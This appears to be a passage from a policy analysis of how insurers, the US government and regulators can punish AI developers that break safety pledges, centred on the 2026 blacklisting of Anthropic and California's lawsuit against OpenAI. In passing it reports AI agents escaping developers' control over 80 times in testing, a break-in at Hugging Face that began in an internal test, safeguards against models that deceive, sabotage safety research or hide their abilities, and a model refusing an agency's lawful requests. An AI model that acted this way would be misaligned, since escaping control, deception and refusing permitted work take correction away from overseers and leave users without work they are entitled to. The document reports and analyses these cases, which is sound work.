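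One objection to a government backstop is that it weakens the discipline insurance is supposed to provide. Suppose the developers' pool held $20 billion and an accident cost $100 billion. Private insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government the remaining $79.5 billion. Without the scheme, a developer with $131 billion might have had to pay the whole $100 billion itself, so the scheme would move most of the risk of its decisions to taxpayers.

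CSIS recognises this danger. It prefers the nuclear design to the federal programme for terrorism insurance because industry would lose its own money first. The July report described the terrorism programme as a subsidy that had encouraged risk-taking. CSIS also recommends preparing the backstop now but waiting for data on AI losses before putting it into effect. But it goes too far when it says a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. A developer could take larger risks from the day the backstop began, even if no claim ever reached the government.

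The government could reduce the problem by charging developers for the guarantee or recovering its money from them after an accident. It could also withdraw the guarantee from a developer that broke its safety framework. The developer's lenders and insurers would then face a much larger possible loss, which would give them a reason to object to a breach before the government acted. Losing the guarantee would be a stronger sanction than losing a $300 million policy, but a government might hesitate to withdraw it from a company it considered important to the economy.

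Any such scheme needs a precise trigger. Merck, a drug company, and its insurers disagreed over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they settled the $1.4 billion dispute only in January 2024. A dispute that long over whether a developer had broken its framework would end far too late to affect a model's release.

CSIS wants the law to define in advance which AI failures count as a catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. That would settle when the government pays, but not whether a developer had broken its framework, which licensed private verifiers might be able to judge. CSIS separately recommends such verifiers to test AI systems against published standards and give insurers information they can trust. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers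 could choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing would help if the licensing body revoked the licenses of lenient verifiers. Insurers could add a second check by hiring the verifier themselves, since they would lose money if it overlooked a danger.

Insurers could start estimating their largest potential losses before any of these schemes exist. The US terrorism insurance programme asks insurers each year to calculate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends adapting this exercise to AI. An insurer could, for example, work out how many of its clients use the same model and what it would owe if that model failed. This would not punish any developer, but it would show insurers which developers they most needed to inspect.

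## The US government's blacklisting of Anthropic

A government can order other organisations to stop dealing with a company, while customers, suppliers and insurers can only try to persuade each other to do so. The US government used this power against Anthropic on 27 February 2026, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's models and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it.

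The US government blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to lift two restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic had not broken a safety pledge. A federal judge in California struck down most of the government's measures in August, but a narrower ban on using Anthropic's products in defence work was still in force in early December.

### Two restrictions on military use

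US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations, mostly from emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance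 that existing law did not address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement, WFMD reported. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly defended the Pentagon, arguing that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful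 uses of its product.

The two restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. A commander clearly cannot wait for a software company's approval, and the restrictions would not have made one do so.

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could have ended the agreement and hired another company. Instead, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

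### How the orders worked

Trump posted his order to the agencies on social media more than an hour before the deadline. Agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk.

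A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain work. Hegseth used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects sensitive military computer systems from sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Before using it, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on government supply chains and defines the risk more broadly. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, four days after announcing the decision.

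Many agencies had already acted by then. On 27 February, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the government's shared AI service, and the federal personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. The president had told them all in a post what to do and when, so they did not have to agree on what Anthropic had done wrong.

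Contractors were harder to organise because they were separate companies with their own reasons to keep using Claude. Hegseth dealt with free-riding by putting their defence work at risk. Suppose an engineering firm earns $50 million a year in profit from military contracts and saves $1 million a year by using Claude for its other clients. In a voluntary boycott, it would do best to keep Claude. Under Hegseth's order, it would do better to drop Claude if it saw more than a 2% chance of losing those contracts.

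The Pentagon could have punished a disobedient contractor without taking it to court. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly decline to hire that company again. The Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The certificates gave it a way to find free-riders as well as punish them.

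The Pentagon therefore had the kind of power over other companies that a merchant guild needed over its members. Lin called the contractor ban a "secondary boycott". Private companies that organised one would have run a serious antitrust risk.

Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because all three sell cloud services to the military. Anthropic depends on all three, so losing them could have hurt it far more than losing some customers. None of them publicly cut Anthropic off, and Amazon agreed to its ten-year computing deal with the company in April, after Lin had suspended the order.

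### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the orders, and xAI reached a similar agreement in February. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The government could refuse Anthropic's products because it had other developers to turn to.

The military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of the story.

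In a memo to his staff that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". As the head of a rival company, he was not a neutral judge, and he wrote the memo before OpenAI changed the agreement. After the consumer backlash, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, which resembled one of the two limits the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping. Outsiders can't tell how much the wording differed without seeing both complete contracts.

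Any sanction is easier to impose when another developer is ready to replace the one being punished, but the replacement then profits. If the government dropped a developer for skipping safety tests and bought from one that had done them, the sanction would reward safety testing. In this case, the Pentagon moved its business to companies that had been more willing to accept its terms. A developer considering similar restrictions could see that a competitor might take its contract the same day.

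### What the ban cost Anthropic

Several of the figures for Anthropic's losses come from the company's own statements in court, where it had every reason to emphasise the harm.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | Undisputed in court |
| Business customers that asked about the ban | More than 100 | Anthropic's claim in court |
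| Partner that switched to another model for work with the drug regulator | One, with a multi-million-dollar annual contract | Anthropic's claim in court |
| Expected loss of revenue from defence contractors and similar clients under the full ban | 50% to 100% | Anthropic's estimate in court |
| Expected loss of total revenue in 2026 under the full ban | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic's estimate in court |
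| Government agencies' share of annual revenue | Less than 1% | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Anthropic's prospectus |

Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports the share of revenue, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the half-year total.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its first-half pace. The bigger danger was that contractors would stop buying from Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that some contractors had already ended contracts and suspended partnerships, but did not give a total for the losses.

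Anthropic's revenue still grew over the same months, from roughly $5 billion in the first quarter to about $17 billion in the third. The government cited news of this growth as evidence that its actions had not damaged the company's reputation.

Lin gave the argument little weight because she had suspended the orders on 26 March. Hegseth's wider ban had lasted less than a month, so Anthropic's later growth does not show how a year-long ban would have affected the company. But the designation under the second statute stayed in force throughout, so the growth is reasonable evidence that a ban confined to defence work did not seriously weaken Anthropic, although the company might have grown even faster without it.

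If the wider ban had lasted, it could have changed a developer's decision about releasing a model early. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would equal about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing 9% for a year would cost a developer about 1.1 months of revenue. That is more than the 0.45 months of revenue gained in the earlier example by releasing a model three months early if the advantage was brief, but less than the 1.65 months gained if part of the advantage lasted.

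The government also had a faster way to hurt Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance. A single order had led to every customer losing access, which no boycott had achieved, without relying on any customer's willingness to leave. The department later lifted the restrictions.

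### How far the government kept to its own ban

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline for ending all activities involving the company was eventually set for 30 September. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the military was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, but he did not say that it had stopped using Claude completely. He also complained that Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record.

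Other parts of the government, meanwhile, had a reason to return to Anthropic. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and briefed senior officials on it. News reports soon said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. These agencies were in effect free-riding on the government's own boycott because they wanted access to Mythos.

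### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war.

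Lin gave her full decision on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin did not accept this. The Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. It is hard to believe he would have written this to a company he expected to sabotage American weapons.

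She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company had no chance to answer the accusations before the penalties took effect. An answer could have corrected the mistaken claim in Michael's memo that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. The company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the military and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. The government eventually abandoned the claim.

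Hegseth had also broken administrative law. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

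### Why the appeals court disagreed

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so the company's motives did not matter. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could influence how it behaved.

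The judges relied on two incidents, which Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a military operation would break its terms of use. Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

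The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. It thought hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind, and the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, made the matter urgent. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no causal link to the company's public statements. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same record.

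Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute required malicious intent too. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would make a logistics company a supply-chain risk for refusing to send unprotected employees into a war zone, or a cloud company for threatening to suspend service over unpaid bills.

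The majority reasonably worried that an AI model's training might cause it to refuse a lawful command at a critical moment, however good its developer's intentions. But almost every software company controls its product before delivery, so a definition based on control barely limits whom the Pentagon can exclude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail. But the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

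| Measure | Who had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Every company doing business with the military, in all its work | Blocked by Lin; the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to sensitive military computer systems | Blocked by Lin |
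| Designation under section 4713 | Contractors, in their work for the Pentagon | In force; rehearing request pending |

The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Under the surviving designation, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. They can still use Claude for commercial clients, though it is less clear whether they can use it for office tasks that support both commercial and defence work. The Pentagon can therefore still police free-riding within defence contracts, but it can no longer control the rest of a contractor's business.

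### Using procurement against a broken pledge

A government that wanted to punish a broken safety pledge could organise a refusal to deal much faster than any private group could. But direct government sales made up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing such sales would hardly hurt a developer in a similar position. Most of the pressure came from forcing contractors to choose between Anthropic and their government contracts, and Hegseth had no authority to do that outside their defence work.

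Under existing procurement rules, agencies can take the more modest step of debarring a company, which excludes it from government contracts, normally after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors then need a compelling reason to give that company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. The rule exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard AI subscription, so Congress would probably have to change the rule to stop contractors from using a debarred developer's models.

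A serious breach of a government contract can justify debarment, so an agency could write a developer's safety framework into its contract. If an independent auditor found that the developer had released a model without a required test, the agency would send the developer the evidence and allow, say, thirty days for a reply. The agency would then have to explain why a smaller penalty, such as withholding payment, was not enough. It could bar the developer until it completed the test and published the result.

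This would avoid the main faults Lin found, but it would take weeks or months, and the developer might be selling the model the whole time. A temporary suspension could shorten the delay if the agency had evidence of immediate danger.

Better procedure would not stop a government from using its buying power against safety. "All lawful uses" was a contract term, and an agency could give a developer proper notice, hear its objections and still drop it for insisting on safeguards. The government punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions but not for dropping its promise to pause that same week. Trade associations told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment, and a developer with the same fear might avoid promising limits that the government could later ask it to remove.

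Congress could reduce this danger by allowing a wider ban only after an independent finding that a developer had broken its own safety framework. A defence secretary could still choose another supplier, but could not order the developer's other customers to stop using it over a disagreement about contract terms.

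## Regulators: laws that make a broken pledge punishable

A regulator can punish a developer alone if a law covers the breach. Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union can fine a developer or order its model off the market. Older consumer laws let US officials act against companies that mislead people about safety.

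By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have penalised a developer under these laws for breaking a safety pledge. California came closest in November, when it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

### The available laws

| Law | What triggers it | Who decides | Maximum fine | Use so far over AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | A misleading claim that matters to customers | The FTC or a court | Usually none at first, then $53,088 for each violation of an order | An inquiry into several developers |
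| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, among other failures | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | No public case |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A court | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | The November suit against OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures to SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
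| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the customer's choice. A developer could well be liable if it claimed to have tested a model for hacking ability when it had not. A general promise to build AI responsibly carries much less legal risk, because it would be hard to prove false.

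The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order, which often lasts twenty years, and can then seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating the resulting order. The fine was large, but it came seven years after the settlement, and an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

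People have already asked the FTC to apply this law to AI pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had not met its reporting commitments or tested its models adequately, according to *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). No penalty is known to have followed.

SB 53 requires certain developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to a summary on Mondaq. Its main duties, including this one, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The penalty section, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also covers missing documents, misleading statements and unreported incidents.

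Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it appears to have allowed the change.

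New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill too. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and imposed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban and cut the fines.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do this. A company that signs the code promises to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

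A developer that breaks the code can still comply with the Act, but it would have to show that it had met its legal duties in some other way. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information or refuses to let officials evaluate its model. The EU therefore depends less than California on proving that a developer broke its own rules.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, against OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

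At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

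The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest on public tests of autonomous work, so the company could not be sure the new model lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

Evidence is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. If uncertainty about a model's abilities counts in the developer's favour, a developer with poor tests will have fewer duties than one with good tests.

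The legal question is closer, because courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it but are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but the penalty section has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law but did not publish it until May, so it could also dispute which document bound it in February.

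The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months after the release, the office had announced no case about the model. An investigation may be under way, but a customer or insurer waiting for an official finding would still not have one.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which are easier to check. In its May framework, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation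 of its approach.

The published reports omit the tiers, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately. Doing so might satisfy a promise to assess a model, but not a promise to publish the result. Bonta could demand the internal records to find out whether it had.

### Why California sued under an older law

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance (an activity that interferes with the rights of a whole community). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate controls while assuring the public that it was careful. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

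According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautioned that the larger number does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

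The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Under those older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He also doesn't have to show that the attack threatened a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

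This approach could cover some broken pledges that SB 53 does not. If OpenAI told customers that it monitored its experiments constantly when it did not, the statement could be misleading even if it was not in a safety framework. But the state must prove what OpenAI said and what it did, and no court had ruled on the claims by early December.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major developer had found, and he pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards that followed the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins, but similar failures elsewhere would not excuse misleading statements by OpenAI.

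Four private groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, have asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups cannot collect the state's fines under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can sue when the attorney general does not.

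### Fines beside revenue

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, or about $109 million a day and $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $40 billion. The table compares these figures with the largest fines.

| Fine | Calculation | Amount | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, counted by incident | 80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
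| SB 53, one violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | 1 × $3 million | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| SB 53, every missing risk tier | 3 models × 4 categories × $1 million | $12 million | 2.6 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

In the earlier example, a developer of this size gained at least $1.5 billion by releasing a model three months early. California would need to prove 1,500 separate violations of SB 53 for the fines to cancel that gain. The fine for one violation would therefore barely affect the decision to release early, although the bad publicity and legal costs of a case might.

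The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law could be much larger if a court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing materials individually and made the company pay $302 million. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum penalty for one defendant would be $2.5 billion. Judges often set a lower amount per violation.

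The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals 0.36 months of revenue. That is more than the 0.15 months gained in the example of a one-month head start, but less than the 0.45 months gained from a three-month one. If the developer thought it had only a 50% chance of being fined, the expected fine would fall to 0.18 months of revenue.

Rapid growth weakens the EU's threat further, because the Commission uses revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic entered 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $9 billion. Three percent of that is $270 million, and the company took in that much in about a day and a half during the third quarter. Google's parent company had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so it could face a fine of up to $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue.

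### Orders to stop or withdraw a model

A developer can treat a fine as a cost of releasing a model early, but not an order to withdraw the model, because that removes the product that earns the money.

The EU has the clearest power of this kind. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only within the EU. If EU customers provide 20% of a developer's revenue, withdrawing its only current model there for three months would cost it up to 0.6 months of total revenue, more than the brief gain from releasing the model three months early. The developer would also lose any customers who switched to a rival for good.

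Drug regulators have used such powers for decades. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration the highest rating for accountability in its regulation of medical AI, partly because it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. He describes AI developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six arrangements he compares. He made the ratings alone and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses, but the law clearly differs, since the maker of a medical device generally needs permission to sell it, while a US developer needs none to release a model.

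US regulators can sometimes reach a similar result through the courts or a settlement. Everalbum, a photo app, told users it would delete their pictures when they closed their accounts, but it kept them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the company delete the pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. A developer that trained a model in breach of a specific public promise could face the same demand, although the FTC has never tried this with a frontier model.

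OpenAI is also subject to conditions that other developers are not. When it restructured in October 2025, Bonta's office secured concessions meant to make the company put safety first, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware's attorney general set conditions too, which let a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation halt a model's release. The committee is part of the organisation it supervises, but state officials can ask whether it did its job.

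A government could also order the companies that supply computing power to cut off a developer. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models. No US law clearly lets officials order a cloud company to cut off a developer for breaking its framework. In August 2026, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Representative Lieu's office (2026).

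A court order against the developer could have some of the same effect. If a judge barred OpenAI from running certain experiments without better controls, a cloud company that knowingly helped it violate the order could be in contempt of court. The cloud company would have a strong reason to refuse, even without an agreement with its competitors. It could also cite the order if the developer accused it of acting to help its own models.

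### Who certifies a breach

Customers, suppliers and insurers could act on an official finding that a developer had broken its pledge. But courts are slow to make such findings. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years.

Regulators may also learn of a problem without telling the public. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries that combine and anonymise these reports, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes. A bank could learn from them that incidents had increased but not which developer to avoid. Developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally also stay confidential, even though the attack on Hugging Face began in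 an internal test.

Independent auditors could provide a faster answer. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, creating a framework for independent AI auditing and a public registry of auditors. Buyers can use a registry to check who is entitled to call themselves an auditor, but it does not guarantee that an auditor examined the right promise or that anyone can read the result.

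An auditor would need to identify the clause the developer broke, and the version of the framework that applied, for a finding to trigger a private refusal to deal. The developer should have a short time to reply before the auditor publishes a plain yes or no. An overall score would be less useful because customers might choose different passing marks.

Dario Amodei proposed in a September essay that evaluators from independent organisations work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator present during training could notice a skipped test the same day, while an annual auditor might find it a year later.

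An evaluator's value to customers and insurers depends on whether it can publish findings without the developer's permission. A developer that can remove the evaluator or edit its report still has the final say over its own compliance. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised a similar concern in a letter to Sam Altman, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

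Governments can demand evidence, which private groups usually cannot. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If an attorney general with subpoena power struggles to get records, an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill will probably do worse.

### How willing regulators are

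The FTC has changed direction in the past year. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because it thought the order burdened innovation. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that it had received a formal demand for information, Sellers reported.

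Such a demand requires a company to hand over evidence but is not an accusation. No public complaint had followed by early December. Developers now have some reason to check their public claims about safety, but they have not yet seen the FTC punish anyone for a false one.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight of safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt this self-regulatory framework just as formal investigations were increasing.

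The accord could still have legal consequences. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls and this was false, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency would be punishing the false claim, so a company could avoid the risk by ignoring the accord and saying nothing about its compliance.

States have been more willing to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to the chatbot's users. Those cases mostly concern a product already on sale, so the victims are easier to identify than those of a skipped safety test.

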